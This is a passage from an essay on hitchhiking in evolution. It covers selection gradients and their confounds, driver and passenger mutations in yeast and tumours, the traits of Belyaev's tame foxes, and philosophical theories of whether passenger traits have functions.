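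For the scutellum, the selection differential was statistically significant, but the selection gradient was only about as large as its standard error. Small scutella may have become more common only because they are correlated with short wings.

Lande and Arnold also reanalysed Hermon Bumpus's 1899 measurements of house sparrows after a winter storm, and found gradients of −0.27 to −0.52, favouring smaller birds. These are strong effects compared with the average gradient in later work, which Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, puts at 0.16, or perhaps as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. The thorax gradient comes from 94 bugs and one storm, so its sign is better established than its size.

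### Unmeasured traits

Now suppose that the biologist in the sprayed field measures paleness but doesn't know about the enzyme. *P* is then the single number 1, and the gradient for paleness is 0.4. Paleness has no effect on survival, but a gradient controls only for measured traits, and the enzyme wasn't measured. Catching more insects makes the estimate more precise, but it stays at 0.4.

The forecast for the next generation still happens to be right, because half of 0.4 is 0.20, as before. The mistake shows up only if something such as cross-breeding changes the correlation.

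The error can be large. If Arnold had measured only the stink bugs' thorax, its gradient would have been −0.06 instead of +0.58. Measuring a fifth feature, such as weight, might change the four gradients again. Svensson recounts that, because of this problem, Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw advised biologists in 1987 to treat any gradient as a hypothesis that needs an experiment.

Measuring more traits can also hide a cause of fitness. Suppose the numbers from the insect example apply to wolves, with speed as the first trait and leg length as the second, and long legs help a wolf survive only by making it faster. The gradient for leg length is again zero, because leg length makes no difference among equally fast wolves. Yet lengthening a wolf's legs by one standard deviation would raise its speed by 0.8 and its relative fitness by 0.4. There is therefore selection for long legs, but the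 gradient does not show it because it holds speed fixed.

The insects and the wolves have identical differentials, correlations and gradients, so we can tell them apart only if we know that legs affect speed and that paleness doesn't affect the enzyme. Svensson lists chains of this kind among the causal structures that the standard regression doesn't capture. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, makes the general point that dividing up a change by regression is purely descriptive, and acquires a causal meaning only when somebody specifies what would be altered and what would stay the same.

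Okasha and Otsuka similarly argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms of the Price equation represent causes only if one assumes an explicit causal model. Glymour (2026) objects in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* that their approach leads to models with hidden common causes, whose effects nobody can estimate, and that they set this problem aside for simplicity. The objection is serious for field biologists, who would expect to find hidden common causes in the wild.

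### Shared environments

An animal's surroundings often affect both its traits and its fitness. A well-fed bird may grow heavy and also survive the winter, without its weight having helped. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, looked for this effect in superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds that researchers in Canberra have followed since 1988. Their data cover 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and the heavier ones were more likely to survive, with a selection gradient of 0.108.

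The researchers used the birds' family tree to test whether weight was the cause. If being heavy helps a young bird survive, birds that inherit genes for heaviness should survive better, whatever the season. Fairy-wren nests often hold chicks with different fathers, which makes it easier to separate the effects of genes and nest. The gradient calculated from inherited differences alone was −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.107. Weight and survival also rose and fell together within and between years, as they would if good conditions improved both.

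That would explain why the nestlings had not become heavier over the years despite the apparent advantage of being heavier. The evidence isn't decisive, because the top of the interval is almost as high as the original gradient, so weight may still help a little.

This test can rule out confounding by a shared environment but not by shared genes. Paleness would easily pass the test if insects inherited it together with the enzyme. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off between two measures of selection. The genetic covariance between a trait and fitness includes the effects of unmeasured traits, but it can't distinguish selection on the trait itself from selection on its correlates. Selection gradients can, but only among the measured traits.

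### Traits that hardly ever vary separately

Regression also becomes unreliable when two traits are very closely correlated, even if the biologist has measured both. Suppose the correlation between enzyme and paleness is 0.99 instead of 0.8. The true differentials are then 0.5 and 0.495. If the biologist overestimates the second by 0.01 and writes down 0.505, the gradients are

*β*₁ = (0.5 − 0.99 × 0.505) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.00

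*β*₂ = (0.505 − 0.99 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50

This small error has moved the whole estimated effect from the enzyme to paleness. With a correlation of 0.8, the same error would have given gradients of 0.48 for the enzyme and 0.03 for paleness, which is close to the truth. The denominator would then have been 0.36 instead of 0.02, and dividing by the smaller number magnifies any error far more.

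At a correlation of exactly 1 the denominator is zero, and *P* has no inverse. Both differentials are 0.5, and any two gradients that add up to 0.5 fit the data equally well. That is the situation in Sober's toy, where only repainting the balls could separate the two traits. (Some traits can't vary separately even in principle, which raises a harder question about whether selection favoured one of them at all.)

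A larger sample helps when the correlation between two traits is high but imperfect, because it contains more of the rare individuals that have one trait without the other. Biologists also sometimes drop one trait from the analysis or merge the two into a single score. If they drop a trait that affects fitness, its effect can be wrongly attributed to the trait that remains. If they merge the two, they can't tell which one affected fitness.

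### Altering the trait

The most direct way to test whether a trait causes fitness is to change the trait and leave the rest of the animal alone. Male long-tailed widowbirds grow tails much longer than their bodies. If males with longer tails attract more mates, the tail may be the cause, or males in good condition may grow long tails and attract mates for other reasons. Malte Andersson (1982), whose experiment Svensson describes, shortened and lengthened the tails of wild males by cutting and gluing feathers. The males with longer tails had more mating success. Since Andersson, not the males' condition, determined the length of each tail, the tail itself must have affected mating success.

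An experiment on a trait doesn't identify what in the environment makes the trait useful. Lande and Arnold acknowledged the same limit in their own method, which can identify the traits under selection but not the environmental agent. The stink bugs with long wings, for example, may have died because of wind, waves or cold. If researchers can remove the suspected agent, as when they keep plant-eating insects off some plants but not others, they can see whether the selection gradient changes without it.

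In 1977 a drought killed most of the medium ground finches on Daphne Major, one of the Galápagos islands. The birds ate the small seeds first, and the survivors had to crack the large ones that remained. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, every trait that researchers had measured increased, including beak length. The selection gradients indicated selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks, with no sign of selection on beak length itself. An unmeasured trait could have produced that pattern, and researchers cannot rule this out by giving finches deeper beaks. But separate observations showed that finches with deeper beaks can crack larger seeds, as the survivors had to.

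## What have breeding, yeast and tumours shown about passengers?

Andersson could lengthen a widowbird's tail without changing the rest of the bird. Biologists can run a similar test on single mutations in yeast, because they can freeze samples as a population evolves, thaw them later, and cross the evolved cells with their ancestor. Nobody can cross the cells of a patient's tumour, so cancer researchers estimate the number of passengers statistically. Breeders of farm foxes chose which trait to select for, but people still disagree about which other traits came with it.

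### Yeast mutations that rise together

Lang, Rice and colleagues tracked mutations in 40 yeast populations for 1,000 generations (*Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, 2013). They sequenced each population about every 80 generations and found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of roughly 10% or more. Of these, 253 spread through their whole population.

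The yeast reproduced only by division, without recombination, so a helpful mutation carried along every other mutation in the cell where it arose. Mutations did rise in groups, which the researchers call cohorts. Several mutations in unrelated genes rose together from low frequency and stayed together until they all took over the population or all disappeared.

A cohort can contain more than one helpful mutation, and a helpful mutation can be lost because the others in its cohort don't help enough. In one population, a lineage with a mutation in the gene *SPC3* was spreading when a rival cohort appeared with mutations in *WHI2* and *ROT2*. The first lineage declined until it gained a mutation in *YUR1*, and it outcompeted the rival after gaining its own mutation in *WHI2*. The rival's mutations died out, although mutations in both *WHI2* and *ROT2* spread repeatedly in other populations.

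Lang and colleagues also measured how fast each mutation initially spread, which depends on the mutation and on the rest of the cell's genome. Among mutations that initially spread equally fast, the neutral ones were as likely to take over as the helpful ones. So a mutation's success is poor evidence that the mutation itself helped.

Better evidence came from comparing populations. If the mutations had been scattered at random over yeast's 5,799 genes, about two genes would have had three or more, but 24 did. Only one of the 141 mutations in those genes was silent, meaning it left the protein unchanged, compared with 19% of mutations in genes that were hit once. Chance is very unlikely to produce that pattern, so most of the mutations in the 24 genes were probably drivers. But these genes contained only 14% of all the mutations, and some mutations elsewhere could have been drivers that happened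 to arise only once.

### Separating the mutations by crossing

In one yeast population, mutations in two genes had spread to every cell and a third had nearly done so. The three genes were *ELO1*, *GAS1* and *STE12*, and cells from this population were on average 4.3% fitter than the ancestor. The researchers crossed evolved cells with the ancestor and collected 80 offspring. Each offspring had an even chance of inheriting each mutation, so about ten were expected to have each of the eight possible combinations. This removed the correlation that had made the three mutations spread together. Offspring with the *GAS1* or *STE12* mutation grew better than those without it, but the *ELO1* mutation made no difference to growth, which showed that it was a passenger.

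Sean Buskirk, Ryan Emily Peace and Gregory Lang did this on a larger scale in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations* (2017), with 116 mutations from 11 lineages. They produced thousands of offspring with random combinations of the mutations, grew them together and sequenced the mixture as it changed. As Lang explains in *Large-scale study of adaptation in yeast* (2017), a driver should become more common in such a mixture at a rate proportional to its effect, while a passenger should not become more common. About 20% of the mutations were drivers, nearly 80% had no detectable effect, and fewer than 1% were harmful.

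The proportion of drivers depends on the yeast and on the method. Payen and colleagues deleted or added copies of nearly every yeast gene, one at a time, and measured the effect on growth (*High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*). From this, they predicted that about 35% of the mutations in populations short of a nutrient were helpful. Yeast cells with two copies of each chromosome had fewer drivers. Lang's laboratory applied the crossing method to them and found that about 6% of mutations had a measurable effect.

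A third of the 31 cohorts in the 2017 experiment had no identifiable driver. They may have contained drivers with effects too small to measure, or drivers that the sequencing could not reliably detect, such as an extra copy of a gene. They may also have contained mutations that help only in combination.

One such combination in the 2017 experiment was a mutation in the gene *KEL1* and another in *HSL7*. Neither had much effect alone, but together they gave a clear advantage. Suppose that cells with neither mutation or only one have a fitness of 1.00, and cells with both have 1.04. Losing either mutation then lowers an evolved cell's fitness by 0.04. Among crossed offspring, only half of those with the *KEL1* mutation also have the *HSL7* one, so the *KEL1* mutation's average benefit is 0.02. Both figures are correct, but for different sets of cells. I would call each mutation a driver, but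 only in cells that also have the other.

Lang's laboratory later restarted this population's evolution 672 times from six different stages and found other mutations that help specifically when the *KEL1* mutation is present. Deleting the genes did not reproduce these interactions, so a screen that deletes genes one at a time would miss them.

A mutation's effect also depends on how the yeast is grown. The populations had evolved in unshaken plates. When researchers shook the plates, one evolved strain with two copies of each chromosome grew almost 5% worse than its ancestor, even though it carried mutations that helped in unshaken plates. Researchers therefore have to measure a mutation's effect under the conditions in which it spread.

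### Counting drivers in tumours

A tumour's cells also divide without recombination, so a driver mutation carries along every mutation its cell had already accumulated. *Catch my drift?*, a review of genetic differences within tumours, compares this to a commuter train, which has one driver and many passengers. The terms "driver" and "passenger" came into general use in cancer genetics around 2007, when researchers began sequencing hundreds of genes in large collections of tumours. In *Patterns of somatic mutation in human cancer genomes* (2007), Greenman and colleagues found more than 1,000 mutations in 210 cancers and concluded that most were passengers. They defined a driver as a mutation that gave the cell a growth advantage and had been selected for that reason.

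Cancer researchers count drivers by comparing protein-changing mutations with silent ones. A gene specifies a protein in units of three bases, and several units can specify the same building block, so some one-base changes are silent, meaning they leave the protein unchanged. Silent changes rarely affect how a cell grows, so their number shows how many mutations the gene would collect without selection.

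Suppose that, given a set of genes and the ways their bases tend to mutate, we expect three protein-changing mutations for every silent one. If the tumours contain 100 silent mutations in those genes, we expect 300 protein-changing ones. If they contain 585, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.95. This ratio is called dN/dS. A value of 1 is what neutral mutations would produce, a higher value indicates that selection favoured some of the protein-changing mutations, and a lower value indicates that selection removed some. The excess here is 285 mutations, or 49% of the 585. In general, if selection removed none,

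share that are drivers = (dN/dS − 1) / (dN/dS)

Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, found a ratio of 1.95 for 369 known cancer genes in 689 breast cancers. So even in these known cancer genes, about half of the protein-changing mutations were drivers and half were passengers.

The expected number is hard to estimate because sunlight, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair each tend to cause particular changes at particular sequences, and some of those changes are more likely than others to alter a protein. The researchers used 192 separate mutation rates to allow for this. They also had to exclude inherited variants. Selection over many human generations has already removed most harmful protein-changing variants, so counting inherited ones by mistake makes it look as though selection had removed mutations in the tumour.

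Across 7,664 tumours of 29 types, tumours had an average of about four driver substitutions (one-base changes) in the protein-coding parts of genes. Thyroid and testicular cancers averaged fewer than one, and colorectal and endometrial cancers averaged more than ten. About half of the drivers were outside the 369 known cancer genes. In head and neck cancers, only 5% of protein-changing substitutions were drivers.

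The calculation gives the number of drivers but doesn't identify them. With enough tumours, researchers can do it for one kind of mutation in one gene. In *TP53*, more than 95% of the mutations that swap one building block of the protein are drivers. In *APC*, nearly all mutations of that kind are passengers, while more than 95% of those that cut the protein short are drivers. Even then, the calculation gives only a probability that a particular patient's mutation is a driver.

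Finding the same mutation in many patients does not prove that it is a driver either, because some sites mutate more often than others. According to BioWorld's *Mutation hotspots don't always signal drivers*, Gad Getz of the Broad Institute and his team challenged the common assumption that a site mutated in many cancers must be a driver. Yeast biologists also have to consider mutation rates when a gene is mutated in several populations, although differences in rate would not explain why so few of the mutations were silent.

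The Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes also looked outside the protein-coding parts of genes. It covered 2,658 people with 38 types of cancer, as Precision Vaccinations' *Yale Cancer Research Focuses on Drivers and Passengers* (2020) reports. The project's main paper, also from 2020, put the average at four to five drivers per tumour, and found none in about 5% of tumours. The 2017 average is close to this, but it covers only one-base changes in coding DNA, including those in cancer genes nobody has identified yet. The 2020 project included other types of mutation, but had to identify each driver.

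### Are the passengers harmless?

Martincorena and colleagues found almost no sign that selection removes harmful mutations from tumours. They estimated that the average tumour had lost fewer than one coding substitution in this way, under 1% of the total. Selection removes a much larger share of mutations when species evolve. Between two related gut bacteria, *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, dN/dS is about 0.06, so selection has removed at least 94% of the mutations that swap one amino acid in a protein for another.

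One explanation is that most passengers do no harm. A cell usually has two copies of each gene, and a tumour cell may not need many of the genes that a whole body needs. But the same result would appear if many passengers were slightly harmful and selection could not remove them. Without recombination, a harmful passenger in a tumour stays linked to the driver it came with.

Tilk (2019) sorted tumours by their number of mutations to test this second explanation. Selection for drivers and selection against passengers were both weaker in tumours with more mutations, as expected if linked mutations interfere with selection. In the version published in 2022, dN/dS for passengers was about 0.56 in the tumours with the fewest mutations and close to 1 in the rest.

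Tilk found that tumours with few mutations show more selection even among mutations that arose during the tumour's growth. This counts against the explanation that selection was strong in healthy tissue and stopped once the tumour formed. In that case, tumours with few mutations would show more selection because a larger share of their mutations would date from before the tumour, and mutations that arose later should not show the pattern.

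The two results can both be true, because an average over all mutations depends mostly on the tumours that have the most. It can be close to 1 even if selection is removing many mutations from tumours with few. I find the evidence that some passengers are harmful convincing. How much harm they do is less certain, because the estimates depend on a model of how tumours grow.

Other supposed passengers may help the tumour a little. Precision Vaccinations reports a Yale analysis of the pan-cancer data, which found that passengers could help explain about 10% of cancer cases. If that is right, some of them are weak drivers that earlier methods missed.

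### Selected for, but not for causing cancer

By middle age, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* occupy most of the normal human oesophagus. The same mutations are less common in oesophageal cancers. Yet *NOTCH1* has a high dN/dS in those cancers, which by the usual reasoning would mean that its mutations drive the disease.

*Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* found that, in mice, cells with the mutation outcompeted their neighbours in healthy tissue, and losing the second copy of the gene increased the advantage. But the mutation impaired tumour growth. There was selection for the mutation in healthy tissue, and the cancers that have it probably inherited it from the healthy cells they grew from.

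Cheek, Blohmer and colleagues (2025), in *Age distinguishes selection from causation in cancer genomes*, therefore estimated how much a mutation changes a cell's chance of starting a cancer. If a fraction *x* of normal cells and a fraction *y* of cancer-founding cells have the mutation, the estimate is

[*y* / (1 − *y*)] / [*x* / (1 − *x*)]

Suppose 40% of normal cells have a mutation, but only 20% of cancers started from a cell that had it. The odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.67, or about 0.4, so the mutation appears to protect against cancer. If 1% of normal cells and half of cancers have it, the odds ratio is 99.

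Cheek and colleagues used tumour and normal tissue from the same patients and obtained values in the hundreds for *TP53* in the oesophagus. The values were around 1 for *EP300* and *FAT1*, which also show strong signs of selection in these cancers. *NOTCH1* mutations appeared to protect against cancer. In the blood, *DNMT3A* and *TET2*, two of the genes most often mutated in healthy people, had values of about 10, while some genes rarely mutated in healthy blood had values between 800 and 10,000.

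These estimates can be wrong if a mutation tends to occur in cells that are already more likely to become cancerous for some other reason. The blood estimates are more prone to this error because the leukaemia and healthy samples came from different people.

Patients' ages provide separate evidence. A mutation that spreads in healthy tissue without causing cancer has had longer to spread in older people, so it should turn up more often in their tumours. A mutation that strongly promotes cancer should bring the disease on earlier. The data fit both predictions. The Institut national du cancer (2026) lists the version since published in *Nature Genetics*, which draws the same conclusion from blood, oesophagus and colon.

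A high dN/dS still shows that there was selection for some of a gene's mutations, but the selection may have happened in healthy tissue, decades before the tumour existed. It therefore doesn't show whether those mutations promote cancer, which anyone looking for a drug target needs to know.

An early mutation can also change which later ones selection favours, much as the *KEL1* mutation did in yeast. *Somatic mutant selection is altered by prior NOTCH1 mutation* found that selection was weaker for *TP53* mutations and stronger for *NOTCH2* mutations where most cells already had a *NOTCH1* mutation.

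### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from commercial fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The breeders tested how each young fox reacted to a person who tried to feed and touch it. They let only about one male in twenty and one female in five breed. After forty years, most pups sought out people and licked their hands, as dogs do.

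Some of the foxes also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, none of which the breeders had selected for. Trut compared how common these traits were in the tame line and in other farm foxes.

| Trait | Tame line | Other farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patch on the head | 12.4% | 0.71% |
| Curled tail | 9.4% | 0.83% |
| Short tail | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears are the best-known result of the experiment, but they were hardly more common in the tame line. White patches and curled tails increased far more.

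Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had changed genes that regulate hormones and development, and that these genes also affect the animal's appearance, which would be pleiotropy. In 2014, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed a specific mechanism involving the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo. Pigment cells, some of the cartilage in the head and part of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, develop from these cells. If tame animals have slightly fewer neural crest cells, or the cells migrate less well, this could cause white patches and floppy ears.

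Lord, Larson, Coppinger and Karlsson objected in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that the traits were older than the experiment. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had kept for fur since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show foxes there with white patches, some of them apparently at ease with people. Lord and colleagues added that traits could have become more common by chance in such a small breeding population.

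Trut, Kharlamova and Herbeck replied that the Canadian foxes were not comparable to Belyaev's tame ones, and that the unusual traits had become more common as the breeders selected for tameness. Melinda Zeder, an archaeologist who studies domestication, argued that Lord and colleagues had set up a straw man by expecting too uniform a set of traits.

The traits are older than the selection for tameness, so that selection can't have created white patches from nothing, as the popular version of the story claims. But the traits could still have been by-products of it. The green balls were in Sober's toy before anyone shook it, and selection for smallness still made them more common at the bottom.

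Chance, or genetic drift, is the more serious objection. A neutral variant's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, so the probability that it ever becomes *k* times as common is at most 1/*k*. White patches were about 17 times as common in the tame line as in other farm foxes. If one dominant variant causes them and it started at the frequency seen in the other foxes, drift had at most about a one in 17 chance of producing that increase. If the variant is recessive, so that a fox needs two copies to show the patch, it had to become only about four times as common, and the limit is about one in four. Neither probability is small enough to dismiss drift, especially since people noticed these traits only after they had become common.

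We know what the breeders selected for here, because they chose the criterion. But we can't infer from this whether the white patches spread through pleiotropy, linkage or chance. The breeders may even have unknowingly scored pups with attractive patches as slightly tamer, in which case there was some selection for the patches as well.

### Which tests could settle the fox case?

Repeating Belyaev's experiment would test whether chance made white patches common. If they became common in ten lines bred for tameness, but not in ten lines bred at random, drift would be a poor explanation. Belyaev had only one tame line, whereas Lang's group had 40 yeast populations. Repetition would not distinguish pleiotropy from linkage if all the lines started from the same founders, because the same neighbouring variants could be inherited together in each line.

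Crossing would help with that, as it would with the pale insects. Breeders could mate tame foxes with unselected ones and see whether tameness and white patches are inherited separately in later generations. If the traits stayed together, the cause could still be linkage too close for the cross to break. The yeast experiments have the same limit for mutations very close together. They also need thousands of offspring to detect small effects, and those are far easier to produce with yeast than with foxes.

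Comparing protein-changing with silent mutations would be of little use for the foxes. The method needs many new mutations that arose independently, as in thousands of tumours, whereas the foxes probably inherited most of the relevant variants from their founders. Even where the method works, it does not show which of a mutation's effects selection favoured.

The breeders could check for their own bias by painting white patches on some pups before the handling test. If the painted pups scored higher, the testers were favouring the patch itself. If they scored the same, we still wouldn't know whether the genes for tameness also produce white patches.

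## Does a trait that only hitchhiked have a function?

Many philosophers of biology would say that the white patches on Belyaev's foxes have a function only if the patches' own effects helped to make them common. If testers scored pups with patches as tamer because they liked the patches, that is part of why the patches became common, and we could say that they are there to win people over. If the patches only came along with tameness, they aren't there for anything.

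Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects theory in the 1980s. On this theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for, and that effect helps explain why the trait is there. The theory assumes that there is a fact about which effect the trait was selected for, but some philosophers deny this.

### Why hearts are for pumping

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, argues that a trait's effects in earlier generations can explain why organisms have it now. One hypothesis is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This can seem odd, since a zebra grows its stripes before they deter any fly. On this hypothesis, though, stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and zebras today have inherited the stripes.

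An effect can also keep something in place without being its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips a pole and can't let go because of an electric current. His grip lets the current through and the current maintains his grip, but nobody would say that his grip is for conducting electricity. The philosopher Larry Wright's 1970s definition of function implied that it is, since the definition required only that a thing be there because of what it does.

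Millikan's 1984 definition adds selection. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out its conditions. Roughly, an item such as your heart has the function of doing *F* if

- some of its ancestors, such as the hearts of earlier animals, did *F*;
- those ancestors had a feature that made them do *F* more often than rivals without the feature;
- this difference helps to explain why the item exists now.

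Pumping meets all three conditions. Earlier hearts pumped, hearts with a certain structure pumped more reliably than others, and the genes for that structure spread as a result. Thumping meets only the first two, because the same structure made earlier hearts thump but the thumping doesn't explain why the genes spread. Neander's 1991 definition gives the same answer. On that definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that both contributed to the ancestors' fitness and caused the genes behind the part to be selected.

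Knowing that a trait's bearers did well isn't enough to identify its function. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, uses the example of polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. To conclude that the coat is for warmth, we have to know that selection was for warmth and not for weight.

The theory also implies a standard for malfunction. A diseased kidney that can't filter blood is malfunctioning, because filtering blood is what earlier kidneys did and so is still its function. A pure passenger has no function, so it can't malfunction. A heart that pumps normally but makes no sound is therefore not malfunctioning, and if white patches are passengers, a tame fox without one doesn't have a defective coat.

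### Neutral and harmful passengers

The *ELO1* mutation spread through a yeast population as a passenger, so it has no function. The mutation is a new version of the *ELO1* gene, and the gene itself may still have a function, because earlier selection could have favoured it for what it does in the cell.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that some versions of the theory can't exclude neutral traits. Animals inherit the red colour of heart muscle as reliably as the heart's ability to pump, and they inherit silent mutations along with useful genes. If being inherited were enough to give a trait a function, the red colour would have one. This is a good argument against the definitions they target, which leave out *selection for*. It doesn't affect Millikan's and Neander's definitions, because redness never helped any heart to be passed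 on.

A harmful trait that only hitchhiked has no function either. If a heavy coat tires a bear, the weight is a side effect of having a warm coat, and the coat is not malfunctioning. But a side effect may do harm by making another part malfunction. The function of haemoglobin S, the variant behind sickle-cell disease, is to protect against malaria. In people with two copies of the variant, red blood cells that stiffen and block small vessels are failing to perform their own function of carrying oxygen.

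Some drivers are harmful too. Fruit flies can carry a gene called segregation distorter, which disables sperm that don't contain it. A male with one copy therefore passes it on in 95–99% of his working sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene spreads because it disables other sperm, so on the simplest version of the theory, disabling them is its function. According to Buller, biologists don't attribute functions to genes that subvert the organism like this. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore added the requirement that a part must have contributed to the fitness of the larger system that contains it. Under that requirement, segregation distorter has no function, even though it is a driver.

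### A useful passenger that made no difference

Suppose a mutation for DDT resistance arises next to a new version of a digestive enzyme gene that works exactly as well as the old one. After the sweep, every insect digests its food with the new version and would starve without it. But digestion did not make the new version spread, because insects with the old version digested equally well.

There was no selection for the new version over the old one. A defender of Millikan can reply that, much earlier, there was selection for having a working enzyme over having none, and that both versions descend from the enzyme selected then. The enzyme therefore still has the function of digesting food, and only the small difference between the two versions has no function.

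This reply fails if no such earlier selection occurred. Buller describes an inherited trait that helps an organism make eggs or sperm, in a population where no mutation ever produced an alternative. Selection requires variation, so there was no selection for the trait, although the organisms could not have reproduced without it. Similarly, if all the competing versions of a complex organ contained an identical part, there was selection for one version of the organ but none for that part. Drift can also make a helpful trait common without selection for it.

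Such cases may not be rare. Buller cites a survey of field studies that found selection for many features of body form, few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because physiological and biochemical traits vary less.

Buller therefore proposes a weak theory of function. A trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait is hereditary and producing that effect contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, even if no rival trait did worse. On this theory, the new version of the enzyme has the function of digesting food, and the part that never varied also has a function within its organ. Heart sounds still have no function, because they contributed nothing to fitness.

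A possible objection is that this gives functions to too many traits. A flying fish must return to the water to survive, and its weight brings it down, so bringing it down would count as a function of having weight. Buller answers that having weight isn't hereditary in the relevant sense, because no gene variant could produce a weightless fish. How much a fish weighs can vary genetically, and a particular weight might have the function of making flights longer.

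I think noses are a harder case for the weak theory. People have worn spectacles for centuries, and seeing well has presumably helped some of them to survive and raise children. Noses are hereditary and can vary genetically, so holding up spectacles meets both of Buller's conditions. Yet it is the standard example of something a nose does that isn't its function. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, points out that noses weren't selected for holding up spectacles, since there were no noseless people who left fewer children because their spectacles fell off.

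Buller and Neander also disagree about what functions explain. Buller argues that selection changes how common a trait is but never explains why a particular animal has it, since the animal has it because its parents did. Neander had argued in 1995 that selection can explain this, because complex traits need several mutations in sequence, and selection for the early ones makes the later ones more likely to appear in animals that already have them. Buller accepts this for the population, but denies that it makes the complete sequence more likely in one individual than in another. Garson accepts Buller's conclusion about individuals, but holds that a statement about the function of stripes explains why zebras in general have them.

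A past contribution to fitness cannot by itself explain why one version of a trait replaced another, since both versions may have made the same contribution. We can use the weak theory to describe what the new enzyme did for the insects that had it, but to explain why it spread, we still have to mention DDT resistance.

### A passenger that selection later keeps

Now suppose the farmer stops spraying the pale insects and birds begin to hunt in the field. The soil is pale, so the birds catch mostly dark insects. Paleness first spread by hitchhiking, but there is now selection for it as camouflage.

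On Godfrey-Smith's 1994 account, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently kept it in the population. So paleness acquires the function of camouflage once birds have removed some of the darker insects, even though it first spread for another reason. Similarly, fossils suggest that feathers first evolved as insulation in dinosaurs and only later became useful for flight.

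Tying functions to recent selection also explains how a trait can lose its function. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but selection for flight no longer helps to maintain them. It is less clear how recent the selection must be. The philosopher Paul Griffiths suggested counting selection over a period long enough for the trait to have declined noticeably if it had been useless.

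Selection can maintain a trait without ever having made it more common. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, discusses a bird population that starts out entirely aggressive and is then invaded by peaceful birds. Aggression declines to a stable level and persists there because aggressive birds win contests for nesting holes. In Okasha's view, winning those contests is the function of aggression, even though the trait has only become rarer.

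If no dark insects were left when the birds arrived, paleness would still hide the remaining insects, but there would be no selection for it until a mutation produced a dark one. On accounts based on recent selection, paleness would have no function. In *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function*, Peter Schwartz addresses gaps in variation by allowing a trait to keep its function while it remains useful, provided that there was earlier selection for the useful effect. Paleness would still have no function on his account, because there was never any selection for it. On Buller's weak theory, however, it would have a function as soon as the camouflaged insects had descendants.

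### Functions without a history

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on how a part came to exist, whether by selection or otherwise. In his account, a part has a causal-role function if it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. To find the heart's function in circulation, we break the body's capacity to move blood into simpler capacities of its parts and see what the heart contributes.

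A trait that hitchhiked can therefore have a causal-role function. Doctors listen to the heart to find faulty valves, so heart sounds contribute to the capacity of a doctor and patient together to detect disease, though they have no causal-role function in moving blood. Whether a trait has a causal-role function depends on which capacity is specified.

The two accounts disagree about one of Buller's examples. In an invented species, each female mates with several males, and all sperm simply swim towards the egg. A mutation then gives one male some "killer" sperm that attack the sperm of his rivals. Killing rival sperm contributes to his capacity to father offspring, so it is the killer sperm's causal-role function from the start. But they have no selected-effects function in this first male, because he has them through a lucky mutation and not because of anything they do. His sons inherit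 them because they helped him to reproduce, so in the sons killing rival sperm is a selected-effects function as well.

Millikan objects that too many things have causal-role functions. Clouds help plants grow through the water cycle, but that is not what clouds are for. The causal-role account also makes it hard to say that a diseased kidney is failing to do its job, because a kidney that filters no blood doesn't have the causal-role function of filtering it.

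These are reasons to keep both notions and distinguish between them. A surgeon deciding whether a patient can do without an organ needs to know what the organ does now, while a biologist asking why the organ exists needs to know its history. Buller also points out that finding out what there was selection for involves a causal-role analysis of the ancestors' capacity to survive and reproduce.

### Selection without reproduction

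Millikan and Neander tied functions to things that are copied or inherited. Garson argues that this restriction is arbitrary. In Garson's generalized theory, a function is an activity that caused a trait to reproduce more, or be retained longer, than its rivals in a population.

Roloff describes an example from Garson of an octopus with a nerve cell that responds to crabs. The cell connects to two others, one that triggers attack and one that triggers retreat, and the two connections start out equally strong. When the octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, the pain signal weakens the connection to attack, while the connection to retreat remains. The remaining connection outlasted the other because it causes retreat, so causing retreat is its function, even though neither connection has had offspring. Its length and position persisted along with it, but they have no function unless they also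 affected which connection survived.

But differential retention is very common. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain. Hardness explains why the hard rocks are still there, but nobody thinks a crumbling rock is malfunctioning. Garson originally excluded the rocks by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Critics replied that rocks in a pile or a tumbling machine meet this requirement, because they grind one another down.

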